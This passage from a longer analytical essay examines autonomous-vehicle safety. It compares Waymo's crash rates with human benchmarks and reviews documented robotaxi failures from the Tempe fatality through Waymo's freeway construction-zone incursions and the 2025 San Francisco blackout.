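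Waymo employees ran these studies, and the software they tested has since been replaced. The choice of crashes also works against human drivers, because a database of fatal crashes contains only emergencies in which people failed. If a driver in Chandler prevented a death by swerving skillfully, the database would not include that emergency. The reference driver partly corrects for this by showing what ordinary competence would have achieved, but both studies still leave out cases in which people did something cleverer.

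The crashes are also mostly of familiar types. A vehicle turning across oncoming traffic may be deadly, but both people and software have encountered it many times. Good results in such cases are evidence of quick, well-judged responses, but much weaker evidence of how a driver would handle something unfamiliar, such as a van rolling backwards with nobody at the wheel.

### Control at the limit of grip

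Some escapes depend on physical skill that few motorists have. A tyre can produce only so much force before it slides, and braking and turning draw on the same supply. Engineers describe the limit with a circle:

(braking acceleration)² + (sideways acceleration)² ≤ (grip × gravity)²

On dry asphalt, a car's tyres can provide a total acceleration of about 9 metres per second squared for braking and turning. Because the two act at right angles, a driver who brakes at 8 has only about 4 left for turning, so the car may keep going straight when the driver turns the wheel. On ice the total might be 1. Most people discover the limit only when they exceed it, and overcorrecting is one of the more common execution errors in the crash survey that Singh summarised.

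Researchers at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute have built software that deliberately drives a car beyond its stability limit. In a drift, the rear tyres slide continuously, the front wheels point away from the turn, and the driver balances the car with the throttle. A drift is unstable, so the car spins or straightens up unless something corrects it many times a second. *Toward Automated Vehicle Control Beyond the Stability Limits* (Goh, Goel and Gerdes, 2020) describes a controller that drifts an electric DeLorean along a chosen path. It has to control both the car's position and the angle between where the car points and where it is travelling.

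The force from a sliding tyre is the hardest part of a car's behaviour to predict. *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (Djeumou, Goh and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network for that force and ordinary equations of motion for the rest of the car. With less than three minutes of driving data, a Toyota Supra could drift along various paths at up to 45 miles an hour. In 2024 Stanford and Toyota announced that two automated Supras had drifted in tandem. The first car's exact path varied from lap to lap, so the second car's software had to keep working out a new path to follow it closely.

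Software can find new paths with only a small amount of data when engineers build the physics into the program. A robotaxi with this ability might hold its course on black ice where most human drivers would spin.

The researchers worked on closed tracks with specially prepared cars, though, and the second Supra had a cooperative partner. Known physical laws describe tyre forces, but no such laws describe the intentions of a pedestrian or a police officer, so software that can control a drift superbly could still misinterpret why the road ahead is blocked.

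### Crash rates per mile

Driverless fleets have now covered enough miles in real traffic for an overall comparison with human drivers. Waymo publishes the largest record, which covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver through the end of June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of fault, and counts injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo vehicle.

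| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from Waymo's published totals and treat the human benchmark as exact. Those totals imply about 183 injury crashes but only 3 serious ones, so the interval for serious crashes is much wider. The small number of serious crashes is also why Waymo doesn't yet report a separate rate for deaths.

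The human benchmark is an estimate. Waymo bases it on police crash records from the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, about 32 per cent of the total. Waymo acknowledges that the uncertainty in this allowance is hard to calculate, and that it may differ from city to city. The method has passed peer review in a journal, but that review covered an earlier total of 56.7 million miles.

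An independent study reached a similar result using a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined crashes up to the end of 2024. Companies with driverless cars must tell the US regulator about bumps that a private motorist would never report, so the researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent of the 736 crashes in their final sample, which covered several companies.

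In 64 of those crashes the vehicle was a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so the Waymo rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For non-fatal injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). The severity of seven of the 64 crashes was unknown. If all of those and all the human drivers' crashes of unknown severity had injured someone, the ratio for injury crashes would rise to roughly 0.25.

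The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's study puts it at 3.77. The gap is wider in San Francisco, where the figures are 1.27 and 6.71. The allowance for unreported crashes explains some of the difference, and the weighting towards busy districts probably explains most of the rest, since the IIHS used whole urban areas. The overall ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is still almost the same in both studies, because the IIHS also counts fewer of Waymo's crashes. In San Francisco alone, the reduction is about 76 per cent by the IIHS figures and 90 per cent by Waymo's. The finding that Waymo has a lower injury crash rate looks secure, but the exact percentage depends on the benchmark.

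### Objections to the comparison

Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers every operator reporting to the US regulator, Jang (2026) found that 28 per cent of driverless crashes above a severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. The figure for driverless crashes rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only cars with people in them. By this estimate, empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap.

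Waymo replies that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes. This is a strong answer to the suggestion that the whole benefit comes from empty seats, but the reduction in injury crashes would presumably still be somewhat smaller if every car carried a passenger.

The roads differ too. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. Teoh and colleagues couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit. Analysts also object that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues add that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a fleet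 "safe".

The journalist Hughes (2026) criticizes the preparation of the data in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, saying that the records for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues describe much the same problem in their own work. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and they call their method unsustainable as the fleets grow.

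The crash descriptions may be biased because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes and checked its output against the coded fields on the same forms. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model, which was given only the company's description, classified 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the coded fields to decide who hit whom. The three IIHS researchers identified the striking vehicle from the same kind of description, so they may also have undercounted crashes in which the automated car hit the other vehicle, although people are perhaps less prone to this error than the model.

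These rates also cover just one company, Waymo, because no other operator publishes enough mileage to calculate them. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their result to other fleets or to Waymo's future cities. Jang's method uses the kinds of crash that occur instead of mileage, so it cannot show which fleet crashes less often.

### Which crashes the fleet avoids

The average conceals large differences between types of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with an injury, next to the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

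| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving one vehicle only | 72 | 2 |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |

Waymo's cars have almost no crashes that involve only one vehicle. Most such crashes begin with a driver who is speeding, drunk or asleep, so the software does better by not creating the emergency. Waymo's cars also crash less at intersections, and some of that improvement must come from responding well, because other drivers run red lights in front of them too. These events are dangerous but common, and Waymo says its fleet meets them regularly, so they are the kind of emergency that training on examples should handle best.

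The reduction is much smaller, at 59 per cent, for crashes that follow from an earlier collision. Such a collision can send vehicles in unintended directions, so this category may be the closest in the table to an unscripted emergency. But it also includes cases in which one car pushes another into a stationary Waymo, where improvising would not help.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and the Waymo car is seldom the one behind. Jang compared how often driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from the rear. For human drivers as a group the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. For driverless cars it was 0.12, so they hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. The IIHS study found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars about 40 per cent less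 often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

Jang also compared how often driverless and human-driven vehicles were stationary when they crashed. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. When two vehicles crossed paths at a junction, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent. This fits the design of the software, which slows down or stops when it is unsure. In some of these crashes, moving out of the way might have worked better, as it would for the robotaxi behind the runaway van. Crash forms don't record which paths were open to the car, so we can't tell from them how often this was the case.

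### Why averages cannot settle the question

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to cope with many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime, because otherwise their crash rate could not be so far below that of human drivers. This is convincing for common challenges but not for rare ones, because the cars could handle rare emergencies very badly with little effect on their overall crash rate.

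In a purely hypothetical fleet, suppose a car meets an unfamiliar crisis once every million miles, and one crisis in ten ends with somebody hurt:

1 crisis per million miles × 0.1 = 0.1 injury crashes per million miles

Waymo's published rate is 0.67, and the human benchmark is 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.67 came from unfamiliar emergencies. If a software update let the fleet handle all of them perfectly, the rate would fall to 0.57 and the reduction would grow to 85 per cent. If the fleet instead became twice as bad at them, the rate would rise to 0.77 and the reduction would shrink to 80 per cent. Either change is about as large as the margin of error on the published rate, so someone who looked only at the average could easily miss it.

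Suppose further that human drivers hurt someone in only one such crisis in fifty, because they understand what is happening. The fleet would then be five times as dangerous as human drivers in a crisis, as the critics say, but would still have less than a fifth of their injury crashes overall. The overall average would fit equally well if human drivers were five times as dangerous as the software in a crisis.

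Waymo's crash record rules out the possibility that its cars often meet crises and fail catastrophically in them, at least on the streets where they now drive. If the cars met one crisis per million miles, and one crisis in ten killed or seriously injured someone, 271 million miles would have produced about 27 serious crashes from this cause alone. Waymo's totals imply 3 from all causes. By the same statistical method as before, the fleet has a serious crash of any kind no more than about once in 31 million miles. Rarer or milder failures would still fit the record.

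A direct test would measure what share of the unfamiliar emergencies met by each kind of driver ended well. A company could provide the data for its software by sorting and publishing its fleet's sensor logs. Little such data exists for human drivers, because those who escape a strange situation unharmed have nothing to report. If these emergencies happened once every million miles, many people would never meet one in a lifetime of driving, so personal experience is a poor guide too.

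Crash counts leave out some failures. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything isn't counted, even if the patient dies. If a driver swerves to miss a stopped robotaxi and hits a wall, the robotaxi isn't counted either, because Waymo's comparison, like the police data behind the benchmark, includes only vehicles that hit something or were hit. Crash rates also leave out delays. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymo's cars blocked intersections in San Francisco after the fireworks on July 4, 2026, and left some people stuck behind them for more than three hours.

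In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless cars on freeways after they had repeatedly entered closed construction zones. The published comparison excludes freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) presents the restriction alongside the company's figures of 82 and 95 per cent. According to Waymo, three of its cars drove into a closure near Burlingame in one of the incidents that prompted the order, with no injuries or collisions.

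## Cases in which a trained response made things worse

To work out why a car failed and whether it needed a new solution, an outsider has to know what the software detected, what it predicted and how it responded. Crash rates don't include this information, but investigators, regulators and the companies have published some of it about a handful of failures since 2018. In each one, the car did something its developers had prepared it to do, such as slowing gently or pulling over, and the response caused harm or left people in danger.

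### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk where she crossed. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles an hour under the control of Uber's experimental software, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

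| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
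| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. When it briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along her lane as traffic does. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

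The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back from braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, to keep the car from making violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave her no alert when the pause began. By the time it ended, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car, which had already been slowing for a planned right turn, hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

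When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 18 miles an hour, with about a fifth of the energy. Another of Uber's settings also prevented this, because the software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second and so needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum.

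A driver who sees something moving across the road ahead can slow down without deciding whether it is a bicycle or a person. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors.

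Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when a collision is unavoidable. Volvo's own emergency braking, previously off whenever Uber's software was driving, now stayed on. Uber told the NTSB that when it ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Keeping the earlier positions should help with anything that is hard to label, such as a person carrying a mattress, so this change probably helps in far more cases than the one that prompted it.

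### The pullover in San Francisco

At 9.29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing a junction in San Francisco side by side. A woman was walking against the signal in the crosswalk on the far side. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the robotaxi did from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

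The robotaxi had several seconds of warning before it hit the woman. Its forecasts 4.8 seconds before the impact were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan, but the software did not account for that possibility. One of its cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi held its speed for the next second and then tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would have avoided hitting her, but the software took another half-second to send the command to brake. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

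People take about 1.5 seconds to start braking for a surprise. A driver who took that long to react when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and then braked hard, would have stopped several metres short of where the robotaxi struck her, though no human driver could have stopped within those last 0.78 seconds alone. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but it would have been enough for a driver to slow down because somebody had just been hit in the next lane, without tracking her exactly.

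The robotaxi stopped within two seconds of the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged the woman some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise, summarising Exponent's findings, said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. The woman's body made a wheel spin, and the software stopped the car because it was no longer moving normally. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

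Pulling over is one of the standard ways to reach a minimal risk condition, and a considerate driver would do it after a scrape on the door. Robotaxis had also drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. Koopman suggests this may have encouraged Cruise to make them move out of the way quickly. A remote assistant connected to the car within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

If a car hits a person and its sensors then lose track of her, she may well be underneath. Most drivers would think of this, though few have ever been in that position. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The right response was to stay put, which the software could already do.

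Cruise notified NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, of a recall on November 7. In this industry a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company usually addresses with a software update. Cruise said the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", NBC Bay Area reported. Koopman recommends a broader rule. After any collision, the car should wait briefly for a remote assistant and should not move until the software has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who could be under the car. Cars following this rule would sometimes block a lane after a harmless scrape, but the rule would also cover accidents nobody has thought of yet.

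The public version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light, so the company's faults may have been somewhat worse than described here.

### Two cars and one pickup

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a backwards-facing pickup that was being towed, according to Waymo's description in CDLLife's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same towed pickup*. The pickup sat at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo voluntarily recalls outdated software*. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

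Waymo (2024) attributed both collisions to a wrong prediction of where the pickup would go, caused by the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointing in different directions. Most vehicles travel roughly the way they point, so a model that has learned this might predict that an angled pickup will move out of the lane. The car would then keep going into a space that the tow truck never vacated. A person would see the towing equipment, or notice after a few seconds that the pickup kept moving along the road, and stay back. As in Tempe, the object's recent movement was more useful for predicting its path than its type or shape.

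The second car presumably ran the same software and so repeated the mistake, whereas a second human driver might well have coped. But Waymo could correct every car with the same update, which it began rolling out to its fleet on December 20, 2023, and finished on January 12, 2024.

Cruise had corrected a related fault nine months earlier, after its crash with the articulated bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise stated that its software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. Like the two sections of an articulated bus, a tow truck and the pickup behind it are linked but can point in different directions. Cruise's repair did not fix Waymo's cars, which ran different software. Unless operators share what they learn, each may have to discover the same kind of problem separately.

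### Floodwater, school buses and sudden braking

In April 2026, a Waymo car driving without passengers in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be impassable, but the car kept going at a lower speed. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, though nobody was hurt.

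Slowing down is a good response when the danger depends on speed, for example when a child might step off the pavement. It helps much less when the danger is a place, such as a stretch of deep water, because entering slowly still puts the car in danger. Waymo described the defect as affecting roads with higher speeds. Stopping suddenly on such a road can cause a collision from behind, which may be why the software kept the car moving. People also drive into floods, often because they misjudge the depth, but the safe alternative of staying out of the water is well known and requires no ingenuity.

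Waymo's immediate remedy, which covered 3,791 vehicles, was to keep the cars away from floods. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when they could drive. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on May 6. Later that month, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions were apparently not enough on their own. Such restrictions also don't make a car better at handling a flood that the forecast missed.

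American drivers must generally stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that some of its cars had stopped, or begun to stop, and then driven on before the bus switched off its lights or folded in its arm. Waymo also said in the filing that it had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles. If the software applied that aim to school buses, a normally helpful response would have made the cars leave too early.

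Even braking can be the wrong trained response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* covers Cruise cars that could brake unexpectedly with another road user close behind. In some cases the software braked because it had misjudged a risk ahead, and this created a risk of a rear-end collision.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began to offer freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and five more such events occurred on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

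In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incursions happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The formula used earlier for the double-parked van shows how the second fault can arise. If a lorry is drifting towards the car, staying in the lane might get 60 penalty points and crossing the line of cones 40, so the car crosses the cones. Those weights may work well when the closed lane is empty, but they are badly wrong when people are working in it.

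One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit. It then left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. A frightened passenger may misjudge speed, but Waymo's own description of the defect also refers to cars driving "at speed" through construction zones.

Waymo decided on a recall on June 8. Its June 17 filing with NHTSA covered 3,871 vehicles and promised a remedy but gave little detail. Waymo began returning cars to the freeways on June 25, and by the July 2 version of the filing it had updated every car. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority than other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo had also given remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered a zone.

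The three-car incursion near Burlingame that helped prompt California's freeway ban happened on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the ban on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults.

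### Whether the June remedy generalised

Developers who fix surprises one at a time hope that each fix will also cover similar cases. Waymo's June remedy should have had a good chance of doing so, because it addressed construction zones in general. It changed the software's priorities and its ability to recognise a zone, and added a precaution for when recognition failed. Waymo also had strong reasons to avoid another incident. The DMV noted that the November incursion happened despite the corrective action Waymo had taken after the similar events in May. The incursion is therefore stronger evidence against fixing cases one by one than a recurrence after a narrow patch would have been.

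The first incursion that Waymo dated in its filing came about five months after its freeway service began, and the November incursion came about four and a half months after the service resumed. The quiet period after the fix was therefore no longer than the one before it. But Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin in the meantime, and its cars may have been passing many more closures by the autumn. If so, better software could still have produced incidents just as often.

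The number of cars involved is also a poor measure. Waymo's filing lists 13 incursions in April and May, and the DMV counted three cars on November 5. Because cars with the same software tend to fail together, these 16 entries may reflect as few as four independent failures, too few to show whether the rate went up or down.

The most important figure is the number of closures the cars handled correctly. If the fleet met one freeway closure a night after June 25, it would have met about 133 by November 5, and one failure would be a rate of 0.75 per cent. If it met 50 a night, the rate would be 0.015 per cent. The higher rate would suggest that the remedy barely worked, and the lower rate that it worked very well. Even a very low rate may be too high if construction workers are standing in the lane.

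It is also unclear whether the November closure was the same kind of problem. A person would treat a closed ramp in Phoenix and a row of cones in California alike, as "construction zones", but a network may process them as quite different patterns of signs, cones and lights. Neither the DMV nor Waymo gave a technical cause in their first statements about the November incursion. If the software had trouble recognising a new layout, the fix failed to generalise. If it recognised the closure and still entered, Waymo had not fully corrected the priorities it had already identified as faulty.

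### Recognition, repertoire and choice

Three kinds of failure could lie behind these cases. In a recognition failure, the software's representation of the scene is missing the fact that makes its response wrong. In a repertoire failure, it has that fact but no suitable response. In a choice failure, it has both and still selects the wrong response. The table gives the most likely kind for each case, together with a response that would have been enough:

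| Case | Most likely kind of failure | A sufficient response |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Recognition | Slow down for something crossing the road |
| Cruise, before the impact | Recognition | Slow down after a crash in the next lane |
| Cruise, after the impact | Recognition | Stay stopped |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Recognition | Keep back |
| Waymo, flood | Choice | Stop before the water |
| Waymo, school buses | Choice | Keep waiting |
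| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Recognition | Obey the closure signs |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones | Recognition, choice or both | Stay out of the closed lane |

Some of these labels are debatable. In Tempe, a recognition failure became a repertoire failure in the last 1.2 seconds, because Uber's rules prevented the hard braking that would have made the impact less severe. The dragging in San Francisco was partly a choice failure. The robotaxi had braked for an unidentified obstacle in case it was a person, and after hitting it, staying still until somebody had checked would have been safer. In the flood, the software may not have estimated the water's depth, so that could also have been partly a recognition failure.

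The software's trained responses have a clearer gap when a car is already inside a construction zone. The car may have workers on one side and cones and fast traffic on the other, so stopping could be as dangerous as driving on. Waymo's remedy added a lower speed and more help from remote assistants for this situation, which suggests that the earlier software had no good response. The car might have to find a new path out, or cross a line of cones that it would normally have to respect. This is the only point in the eight cases where improvising might have been useful, and the car would not have needed to improvise if it had stayed out of the zone.

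No case in the table required a new solution at the outset. An ordinary driver who understood the scene would have slowed down, stopped, waited or kept out. The critics' third premise, that a good outcome requires a solution nobody supplied in advance, is therefore false in all eight cases. Their second premise is better supported, since several of these scenes were probably outside what the software had learned to handle. The cars were capable of suitable responses, but their software did not interpret the scenes well enough to choose them.

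This understanding is arguably a kind of flexibility, since people learning to drive aren't taught to conclude that a missing pedestrian may be under the car. It isn't improvisation as defined here, because the response is simply to stay stopped. But it depends on much the same general knowledge as improvisation, so a car that cannot draw such conclusions is unlikely to improvise well either.

### How these cases came to be recorded

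These eight failures were chosen because official or company documents describe them, so they can't be used to estimate how often trained responses go wrong. Nobody files a recall when a robotaxi pulls over correctly after a scrape or slows down for water that turns out to be shallow. A fixed response can therefore help in many cases but come to public attention only when it does harm.

The sample also covers only three American companies, two of which no longer run robotaxis. It does not show how well Baidu's Apollo Go, Zoox or Tesla handle similar scenes. In most of the cases, the company involved wrote the official account of the cause, and it may prefer an explanation that a software update can fix. The "and/or" in Waymo's construction-zone filing also leaves unclear which of two quite different faults the company found.

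Recalls probably make improvisation look less important than it is. A company reports a defect when it can say what the car should have done, which is easiest when the answer is simple, such as stopping. If only an ingenious manoeuvre could have prevented a crash, the company may reasonably call the crash unavoidable and change nothing. For example, if the runaway delivery van crushed a robotaxi that had stopped behind it, the crash report would probably record that another vehicle had rolled into a stationary car.

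## Cases at emergency scenes, in blackouts and under police direction

Many of the emergencies that recall notices are likely to miss happen when a fire, a shooting or a power cut suspends the normal rules. The right response may then be something that traffic law usually forbids. Since 2025, bystanders, reporters and regulators have documented several such events, all involving Waymo's cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

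On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Some Waymo cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped at junctions. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, saw five Waymo cars at the junction outside his home. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

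Waymo's software had a rule for dark traffic signals. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm their choice. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer while traffic built up around them.

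A backlog of this kind can appear quite suddenly:

backlog after t minutes = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × t

Suppose the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait 20 minutes. This fits Waymo's statement that the method had worked in smaller outages. Delays can also create more requests, because a car stalled at a junction obstructs the next one.

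The number of requests may not explain everything. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had also cut the mobile phone service connecting the cars to their remote assistants. A rough calculation partly supports this. If the 7,000 crossings took place over five hours and each prompted a request, there would have been about 23 requests a minute, enough to keep about 23 people busy if each request took a minute. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), although that figure dates from March 2026 and covers every city. On these assumptions the staff should have coped on average, so the requests must have come in bunches, taken much longer than a minute, travelled over poor connections or had more than one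 of these problems.

It is also unclear how often the cars failed. Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 vehicles became inoperable, but Axios puts the San Francisco fleet at only about 1,000. The higher figure may count some cars more than once. If there were between 1,000 and 1,500 stoppages at signals in addition to the 7,000 successful crossings, roughly one attempt in six to eight failed, which would be a poor record at a junction.

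People also struggled that day. Police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's rail services ran a reduced timetable. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that robotaxis were blocking some emergency vehicles, so he phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately.

### A failure to improvise or to plan

Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, two of the industry's best-known critics, did not treat the blackout as beyond the software's training. Koopman told Fortune that the software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Cummings told Axios that the blackout was not an edge case, since "California loses power all the time".

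They are probably right that this was mainly a design choice that did not scale. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment. A few people can check the decisions of a small fleet, but they cannot keep up when hundreds of cars need the same check in the same hour.

Even so, a more flexible driver could have got round the bottleneck. A new employee told to phone a manager before every difficult turn will eventually look both ways and go if the manager stops answering. To do the same, the software would have to infer that no answer was coming, that the check existed to prevent a crash, and that waiting had become more dangerous than going. Going ahead would then be a justified exception, though to a company rule rather than a traffic law.

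A safety engineer might reasonably refuse to build a car that can overrule its own safety checks. It would be easier to test a time limit, such as letting a car cross a clear junction after it has waited 30 seconds for an answer. Waymo chose to send its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively" and presumably ask less often. That should help in the next blackout, but not necessarily in some other event that makes every car ask a question at once. Koopman gives the example of an earthquake, and he wants Waymo to rehearse disasters with city officials at its test sites.

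### The fire on Interstate 280

Just before 5 p.m. on August 30, 2025, a burning car set fire to vegetation beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California. The flames jumped the highway, and the California Highway Patrol (CHP) closed it in both directions. The Almanac (2025) reported that officers escorted stranded southbound drivers back the wrong way to an exit.

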